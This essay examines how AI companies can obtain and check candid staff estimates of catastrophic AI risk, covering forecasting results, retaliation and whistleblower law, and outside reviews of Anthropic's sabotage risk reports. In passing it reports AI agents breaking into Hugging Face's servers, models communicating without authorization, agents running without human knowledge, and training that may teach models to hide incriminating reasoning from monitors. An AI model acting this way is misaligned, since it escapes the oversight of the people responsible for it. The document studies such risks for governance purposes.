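Events that would settle a disagreement about AI risk are also hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt by skeptics and people concerned about AI to find short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by roughly 20 percentage points. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.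 They agreed more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

The persuasion tournament's short-term questions have started to produce answers. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. They had assigned these probabilities to what actually happened:

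| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result is evidence for their view of how fast AI would improve. It is much weaker evidence for their higher estimate of extinction risk, because AI could improve quickly without causing extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as green technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued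 the current trend, though the median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate.

The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, so they may have been a poor test of judgment about AI. Still, an AI company shouldn't assume that its best forecasters of benchmark scores also give the best estimates of catastrophic risk. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

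A company can also use early indicators to look for pressure on its staff. Before testing starts, each respondent would write down their current estimate and what it would become after each possible result. The engineer in the example would write 3% now, 11% if the model disables its monitoring and 2% if it doesn't. If the model appears to disable its monitoring and the engineer still reports 3%, the company should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as the discovery that a faulty script shut down the monitoring. If there isn't, the engineer may be reporting a lower risk than they believe, and the company can notice this without ever learning the true risk.

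## Limiting what a candid answer can cost

Scoring rules can make a candid answer slightly more rewarding. But they will matter little to the hypothetical engineer who privately puts a model's risk at 3% if the engineer could lose a promotion or a job for writing that number down. A company that wants candid estimates also has to reduce the harm that giving them can do to an employee's career.

### What an engineer risks

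Some of the possible harms from a candid answer have happened to people at AI companies, though not because of an answer to a risk survey, and others are only plausible.

| Possible cost | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Standing with colleagues | People in experiments move toward their audience's views | Staff think less of a colleague who gives a high estimate |
| Promotion | No known case that involves a risk estimate | Managers favor people who don't delay launches |
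| Equity | Departing OpenAI staff risked losing vested equity if they kept the right to criticize the company | Staff lower their estimates to protect the value of their shares |
| Breach of confidentiality | OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 and accused them of mishandling information | Sharing an estimate or the reasons for it could bring the same accusation |
| Use by outsiders | Regulators and members of Congress have demanded safety records | A court or journalist singles out one employee's estimate |

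The equity can be worth a great deal. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion.

A high estimate could make an engineer poorer by lowering the share price or by getting the engineer fired. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million in shares and will receive another $2 million by staying. The engineer thinks a high estimate has a 2% chance of delaying a launch, which would cut the share price by 5%. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.05 × $4 million = $4,000. A 1% chance of dismissal would add an expected loss of $20,000 in shares not yet received. These numbers are invented, but one answer among many will rarely move the share price, whereas an engineer who is dismissed bears the whole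 loss. The company can't do much about the share price, but it can promise not to punish anyone for an estimate.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. In May 2024 it told former employees that it had not canceled anyone's vested equity and would not. It also released them from non-disparagement obligations, except where the company had accepted the same obligation. The threat could have kept people quiet even though OpenAI never carried it out.

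In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also said that whistleblower laws mostly protected reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared did not involve breaking the law. They asked companies to end non-disparagement agreements about risk and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

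OpenAI and Anthropic have since made written commitments. Later in 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. In the October 2024 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses existed. But in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic indicated that its whistleblowing policy was not public and said it expected to share more soon.

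The institute's questionnaire is a useful checklist for judging any such policy. The question that matters most for a high risk estimate is whether the policy covers credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. Other questions are whether it protects contractors and whether investigators can examine senior managers without management's approval.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

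Korbak was the technical contact for METR while it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had been given the access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and had reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message. They say Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

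OpenAI disputes their version, saying in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

In their letter, the three researchers say that communications about the firings have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is the closest thing to direct evidence that fear is reducing candor at an AI company. But the researchers have a grievance and no longer work there, and they don't say how many colleagues are afraid or what those colleagues have stopped saying.

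Even so, the firings could have this effect whichever side is right. Staff who can't see the reasons for a dismissal have to guess which behavior caused it, and the safest response is to share less. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar problem with an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel files, but it could publish exact rules on what employees may share and with whom.

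### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the strongest American law written for this situation. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

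| Subject | Rule | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation and contracts | A developer may not punish or prevent a covered employee's report of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the law | The employee needs reasonable cause to believe it, and must tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
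| Anonymous reporting | A large developer must provide an internal channel, update the person monthly and inform officers and directors quarterly | The channel is for covered employees who act in good faith |
| False statements | A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation |

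SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that courts could read this definition to cover a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team. The law does not protect contractors. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators removed them in late amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. The outside contractors who talked to Claude models while the biological-weapons filters were off would therefore probably not be protected under SB 53 if they reported a danger.

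SB 53 doesn't mention surveys, but an engineer who gives a 3% risk estimate on a form for a manager might be making a protected report, because the manager has authority over the engineer. The engineer would also need reasonable cause to believe the answer disclosed a specific and substantial danger, and the law doesn't set a probability at which a risk becomes material. Sending the forms to a neutral researcher on another team should encourage candor, but the answer may then lose its protection. The company can reduce that problem by giving the researcher formal responsibility for safety incidents and the authority to investigate concerns.

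The anonymous channel has a similar gap, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. An engineer may use the channel in good faith on a hunch. But if someone discovers who wrote the report and retaliates, SB 53 gives the engineer a claim only if the engineer also had reasonable cause for the belief.

Engineers who do qualify have a fairly strong position in court. They must show that the report more likely than not contributed to their punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The state can also fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, but that is 0.002% of $500 million, so a lawsuit by the employee is the more serious deterrent.

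SB 53 can also help someone who thinks a published rating is dishonest. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government, and a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk now violates SB 53. An engineer who knows that the company concealed a large group of high estimates might therefore have something to report, though one who merely disagrees with a "very low" rating probably doesn't.

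### Federal, New York and European rules

No federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who warn about AI risks. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about dangers to public health and safety, but only from government employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend similar protection to AI company staff. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues still described both as proposals in August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Three broader bills on advanced AI were still before Congress on December 4, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared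 them.

Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission has barred companies from using confidentiality agreements or other means to impede people from telling it about possible securities violations. This rule could protect an engineer who believes the company is misleading investors about a model's risks, but not one who only thinks the risk is high.

New York's general whistleblower law is broader. Since January 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They don't need to identify a law that was broken or predict more than 50 casualties.

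The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, and any of their relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. But it only covers reports of breaches, and an engineer who thinks a model carries a 3% risk, and that the company has assessed that risk properly, has no breach to report.

### The public estimates of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

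Two current employees then publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That estimate includes future models, and he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

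David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also gives the company's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's criticism is about how the company works and doesn't include a probability, but few people can have seen more of how its risk assessments became published text.

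These statements show that some well-informed people hold high estimates. They don't show how common such estimates are, because people choose whether to speak. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them put the long-term risk above 10%. If 2% of those 100 speak publicly, but only 0.1% of the other 900 do, the expected numbers of speakers from the two groups are 2 and 0.9. About 69% of the public speakers would then hold the high estimate, compared with 10% of the staff.

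Fear can have the opposite effect and lower the reported estimates. If the most worried employees also have the most to lose, they may stay quiet while less worried colleagues give interviews. Coxon's remark about sensible-sounding words suggests that even people who do speak may understate their concern. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so there is no simple correction.

Seniority also affects how much a person risks by answering candidly. Hubinger and Marks lead teams and would be difficult to replace, whereas a new hire may have neither their reputation nor their savings. Marks's claim that senior staff worry more may be correct, but he gave no figures, and senior staff may just feel freer to say they are worried.

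Hubinger also did not have to contradict the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". An employee who publicly agrees that AI in general is dangerous may still find it hard to write that next week's release is dangerous. There is no public sign that Anthropic punished either researcher, which suggests that senior staff there can discuss long-term risk fairly safely. It is weaker evidence that they can safely give estimates that could delay a particular product.

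The public reaction could still discourage other people from answering candidly. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's estimate as a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's share sale. A quieter employee may reasonably want to avoid that attention.

Petitions make speaking out safer because they spread attention across many signers. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. But someone can support such tools whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%, so a signature reveals little about their estimate.

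### Subpoenas and written estimates

Officials have begun to demand AI companies' internal records. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

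Members of Congress want to know who foresaw the security incidents. Casar (2026) complained in a September 2 letter to Anthropic that the company had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside had warned it of the danger. He also pressed for logs and for the rules on when staff must escalate an incident to leadership. More demands are likely, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. One senator has joked about how much paper the subpoenas will use, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

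These demands make it more dangerous for a company to give false reassurance. Suppose a company says publicly that its staff see very little risk, while its files show that a third of them put the risk above 1%. A regulator could use the files to argue that the company misled the public. Without the threat of disclosure, the company could be more confident that nobody would compare its files with its public statement.

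The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company a reason not to record its staff's risk estimates. If a model later causes harm, a lawyer suing the company will present one engineer's 3% estimate as a warning that the company ignored, even if 40 colleagues wrote 0.01%. The company's lawyers may therefore advise staff to discuss risk by phone, and an engineer may not want to explain a rough guess under oath. Both can have these concerns without being dishonest, because people write less carefully in an internal survey than in testimony, and a hostile reader can make a tentative number look like a firm conclusion.

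A written record of staff warnings can be worth its legal cost if the company acts on them. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of an incident that would cost the company $20 billion, and that written warnings in its files would add $1 billion in damages. If the warnings lead to improvements that lower the chance to 0.8%, the company saves an expected $40 million and pays an expected $8 million in extra damages. If nobody acts on the warnings, it saves nothing and pays an expected $10 million. The record is therefore most dangerous to a company that collects estimates and ignores them. The legal department may still oppose the survey, because lawyers see the extra damages and rarely get credit when an incident is avoided.

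Avoiding written warnings doesn't remove the legal risk either. Casar notes that, according to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw in late May that the company's models were communicating without authorization, but nobody escalated the significance of this. A company that fails to pass on what its staff know can look as bad as one that ignores their warnings.

There appears to be no published evidence that subpoenas or congressional letters have made AI company staff lower their written estimates or stop giving them. The fired researchers' letter concerns fear of the employer, not of a court. Disagreement at the Federal Reserve fell after members learned of the transcripts, which makes a chilling effect plausible. But those members expected publication, whereas an engineer faces only the possibility of it. The subpoenas and letters are also recent enough that any effect might not be visible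 yet.

Never recording which employee gave which answer is safer than relying on legal privilege or deleting the answers later. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so a survey meant mainly for a public risk report may not qualify, even if it goes through a lawyer. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and it belongs to the company, which can give it up without the employee's consent. Once a company expects a lawsuit or investigation, it has to preserve relevant records, including survey answers it had planned to delete.

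### Protected reporting in aviation and medicine

Aviation has had a system for protecting candid reports since the 1970s. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

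The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report, and returns a slip that the pilot can use as proof of filing.

The proof matters because the FAA will waive a fine or suspension if the pilot files the report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have had another in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or a lack of competence, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The FAA can still record the violation, and the waiver doesn't stop an airline from disciplining its own pilot.

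NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to send out safety alerts. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and traffic control also contributed, so nobody can say how many lives the reports saved. NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report. Likewise, an AI company's anonymous channel can reveal a danger but can't measure how many employees are worried.

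Congress gave American hospitals a similar protection in 2005 with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act. Hospitals can send analyses of errors to specialized safety organizations, and lawyers in malpractice cases generally can't obtain those analyses. Employers may not punish someone for reporting in good faith. The protection doesn't cover original medical records, which patients' lawyers can still demand, and a judge can release protected material for a criminal case under narrow conditions.

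Hospital reporting remained incomplete despite legal protection. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Hospital administrators said staff hadn't considered most of the missed events reportable. Immunity doesn't help when staff don't know what to report, and an AI company's staff may likewise fail to mention a strange test result because nobody has told them it matters.

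One hospital system's experience suggests that lawyers may overestimate the legal risk of candor. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75. Disclosure may not have caused the drop, since there was no control group and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, but it didn't lead to the surge in lawsuits that people had feared.

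Both systems mainly protect accounts of past events. A risk estimate is an opinion about the future, so it rarely exposes the engineer's own mistakes and should need less immunity from regulators, but it needs more protection from the employer. No American law gives AI companies' internal risk estimates the protection that hospitals have for their error analyses. Such a law could encourage candor, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to prove that a reassuring public statement was false. If legislators create one, they should exclude test results and incident logs from protection, as the hospital law excludes medical records, and let regulators compare published ratings with the distribution of staff estimates.

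### Promises a company can make

A company can act before any legislation by writing into employment contracts that no risk estimate, high or low, will affect anyone's pay, promotion or equity. The promise should also cover contractors, whom SB 53 does not cover. It should not excuse someone who invents evidence or leaks model weights, because staff would have reason to doubt that the company would keep a promise that covered everything.

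Dismissals need a separate rule because managers can give another reason for firing someone. If a company wants to fire an employee within a year of their signed safety warning, a board member or outside lawyer should first review the evidence and give the employee written reasons. Such a review would have helped in the OpenAI dispute whichever side was right. The company shouldn't know who gave an unsigned estimate, so it has to protect those employees by not collecting names.

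The company should also tell staff before the survey that a court or regulator might obtain their answers, and explain what those answers would reveal. It can label the estimates as provisional judgments and store them with the reasons people gave, so that readers can see how much evidence supported each number. It should also record how it responded to the high estimates. If it notes that it ran another test because several people were worried about a model, those people have a reason to speak up again, and the company has some evidence of good faith.

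## Having outsiders check the estimate

A company can promise not to punish anyone for a high risk estimate and still publish a rating that doesn't reflect what staff said, because the report's writers decide how to summarize the answers. If an outsider reviews the report, the writers have to justify their summary to someone who understands the subject and may disagree. If they know about the review before they settle on a rating, these conditions are close to those under which Tetlock found that accountability improves judgment.

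A review does less to change what the hypothetical engineer reports. If the engineer believes the risk is 3% but wrote 1% on the form, a reviewer who checks the report against the forms will find they match. To learn about the 3%, the reviewer has to talk to the engineer in private or collect the answers directly rather than through the company.

### Anthropic's 2025 pilot

In 2025, Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR, an outside organization, reviewed the company's pilot sabotage report. Both could read the passages removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked them to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), both groups endorsed the risk rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The process led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of how sabotage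 could happen, and contributed to changes in how it trains models.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review, and Anthropic published it under their names. Internal reviewers know where to look and whom to ask, but they work for the company whose rating they are judging. METR's reviewers didn't work for Anthropic, so they had to rely more on what it chose to tell them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR tried to check what Anthropic told it. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that the company had not held back any information essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities. It also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, which would let anyone who knew of an error object to it.

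METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR privately contact volunteers and other employees for one-on-one interviews. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review, and that person's account did not substantially contradict the company's.

One interview can't establish much. If 20% of the staff who know the subject would contradict the company, one random interview has a 20% chance of reaching one of them, and ten interviews have an 89% chance. If these people are half as likely as their colleagues to volunteer, the chance for ten interviews with volunteers falls to 69%. Reviewers should therefore choose most of the interviewees themselves, as METR's terms allowed.

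Written questions had more effect. Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been an honest error that nobody had a reason to look for until an outsider asked.

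METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of policy breaches related to sabotage risks. Disagreeing with the rating isn't a policy breach, so this reply gives little information about how many staff disagreed.

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new, so METR must have dropped more than half of the original 23. METR says Anthropic addressed many of them in its report, but readers can't see which.

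### Anthropic's unused veto

METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents in the spring of 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a report on Claude Opus 4.6. The other review covers the section on automated research in the February *Risk Report* and includes METR's criticisms of the staff survey.

The terms were similar for both. METR was bound by a nondisclosure agreement, shared drafts with Anthropic and let the company read the final text before publication, mainly to keep sensitive information out. METR could tell readers if Anthropic removed anything, but because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication.

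Anthropic didn't use the veto. METR redacted nothing from its review of the section on automated research. In the sabotage review, it reworded the description of one minor issue because it revealed too much about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's.

An unused veto can still affect a review, because the reviewer knows that the company might block a very unwelcome draft. Anthropic reduced this danger by agreeing to let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the reports. Outsiders could therefore have noticed if a review never came out, though they wouldn't have known what was in it. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

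METR also made it easy to see what its reviews had changed. It published two versions of each review, one about the text it first received and one that took account of Anthropic's corrections, and listed the differences. In the sabotage review, the corrections removed two significant issues and six minor ones. In the review on automated research, METR dropped its two objections to how Anthropic had reported the staff survey.

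METR recommends reading the original versions of the sabotage and automated research reviews. If it had published only the later versions, a company that needed a reviewer to find its mistakes would have looked as careful as one that hadn't made them.

METR could not fully check the staff survey. Anthropic gave it the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, but the materials METR lists don't include the sixteen completed forms. METR also didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave certain nonpublic evidence out of the section on automated research, and Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions there. Reviewers can find an omission much harder to question when the information was never in the draft.

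The timing was also worse than in the 2025 pilot, when METR's comments arrived while Anthropic was still revising its report. METR's official review of the section on automated research began on March 6, 2026. Anthropic had already published its rating and released the model by then, so it had a public position to defend.

### One report on four companies

METR had more editorial freedom in its next project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses the risk that AI agents inside a company start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI.

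METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its nonpublic facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

However, a company could withdraw silently from METR's project at any time before it approved the use of its information. Suppose ten companies join such a project and four have a serious problem. If two of those four leave after seeing their private reports, the public report covers eight companies, and the share with a serious problem falls from 40% to 25% even though no company has fixed its problem. METR names four participants, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth dropped out.

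Companies could also redact or anonymize facts about themselves. METR told readers about missing information only when it considered that information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

METR says with unusual openness that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. No company had a veto, but METR says this dependence affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, its report makes the companies look better than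 they should.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request a review

On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust can ask for a public or private review of all or part of the report.

Otherwise, Anthropic requires an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A heavily redacted report about a model just below that threshold doesn't need one, although Anthropic says it is working toward making outside reviews a regular practice.

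The policy says reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. It doesn't mention friendships or hopes of a future job. It also says reviewers shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR's dependence on good relationships doesn't necessarily disqualify it under that wording, but it is the kind of problem the rule is meant to prevent.

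The Next Web and Mowshowitz both note that the Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 report, but neither gives a reason. Mowshowitz would, at a minimum, request one next time. The August report was already a strong candidate for review because Anthropic had just retroactively raised one of its February ratings and its staff disagreed about whether to raise another.

Anthropic published the review by its model Mythos 5, which had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. This was more raw material than METR had received in the spring, but the review took only 24 minutes. It criticized one section of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them.

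A review like this can find omissions with little effort, but it can't replace an outside reviewer, because Anthropic trained the model that does the review and one of the questions in the report is whether Anthropic's models can be trusted. Staff who expect a model to search their messages for a published review may also become more guarded on Slack, as Federal Reserve officials apparently did when they moved some arguments to meetings without transcripts.

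The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Review | Who chose the reviewer | What the reviewer saw | Who could block publication | Private conversations with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress-Testing Team, 2025 | Anthropic | Unredacted report and other internal evidence | Anthropic, as the reviewers' employer | The reviewers were staff themselves |
| METR, 2025 | Anthropic | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Anthropic checked the text for confidential information | Allowed, but only one took place |
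| METR, spring 2026 | Anthropic | Nonpublic evidence, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups | Anthropic, through a general veto | METR describes none |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | METR ran it with companies that agreed to take part | Internal models and nonpublic information | No company, but each could withdraw or withhold its own facts | METR's summary describes none |
| Anthropic's current policy | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Report with only legally necessary redactions | Nobody, but reviewers must protect confidential information | Not promised |

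The current policy gives reviewers more freedom to publish than METR had in the spring, including freedom to criticize how Anthropic behaved during the review. But reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and the Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

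The Trust could improve every report by requesting a review of about one in three. If it announced its choice only after the draft was finished, the authors would have to prepare every report for an outside reader. If it never requests a review, they will learn that this preparation is unnecessary.

Outside reviews of specific incidents raise the same question of who controls publication. Anthropic agreed to work with METR on an independent review of its 2026 security incidents. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it would publish METR's findings in full, and by what date. Their asking Anthropic suggests that they expected the company to decide.

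### When an outsider asks the questions

METR's 2026 survey of technical workers is an example of an outsider collecting the answers itself. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them mostly through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of the respondents an average of $200 each.

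Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey. The rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR warns that people who have thought a lot about the topic, or who have unusual views on using AI, may have been more likely to start and finish the survey. Paying respondents helps with a long survey but doesn't make such a sample representative.

METR does not mention any promise of anonymity or confidentiality in its published account. The answers were not fully anonymous to METR, which used respondents' employers and locations to estimate their salaries and looked at the public work of two people who had reported very large gains. That was probably acceptable for a survey mainly about productivity, but it would not be for one about how dangerous engineers think their employer's model is.

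METR also asked about cases where AI systems had taken harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence, but it did not analyze those answers in its report. It recommends running a similar survey inside major AI companies. It also wants to question the same people repeatedly, to compare the productivity gains they forecast with those they later report.

An AI company could have an outside reviewer collect its staff's risk estimates, much as NASA handles pilots' safety reports. Staff would send unsigned forms directly to the reviewer, who would give the company only the distribution of answers and the reasons, with identifying details removed. The reviewer could then compare the company's published summary with the actual answers, which METR apparently couldn't do with the Opus 4.6 survey.

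Staff would need written permission to speak to the reviewer. California's SB 53 doesn't list private reviewers among the people who can receive a protected report. Tomek Korbak's disputed account of being fired by OpenAI over how he communicated with METR may also make other employees hesitate to talk to an outsider unless the rules are clear.

### Recording disagreement inside a company

Outside reviewers can check a decision more easily if the company has recorded who disagreed and why. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group may recommend approving deployment, doing more tests or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

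A group recommendation can hide a close vote. Suppose five members want to deploy a model and four want more tests. If the group reports only that it recommends deployment, leaders get the same message as after a unanimous vote. To prevent this, each member could write down an estimate and reasons before the discussion, and the board committee could receive all the written responses along with the recommendation. If leaders overruled the group, they would also need to give the committee their reasons in writing.

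Anthropic sends internal comments on its risk reports to the board and the Trust, which lets dissenters bypass the chief executive. Publishing a whole internal review, as it did in 2025, also lets outsiders see which objections the company left unresolved. But dissenters may write more cautiously if they expect publication. If they agree, a company could publish their arguments without names and let the board see who made them.

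### How much a reviewer's agreement is worth

In all three reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR agreed with the overall risk rating. How reassuring this is depends on how likely METR would have been to disagree with a rating that was too low.

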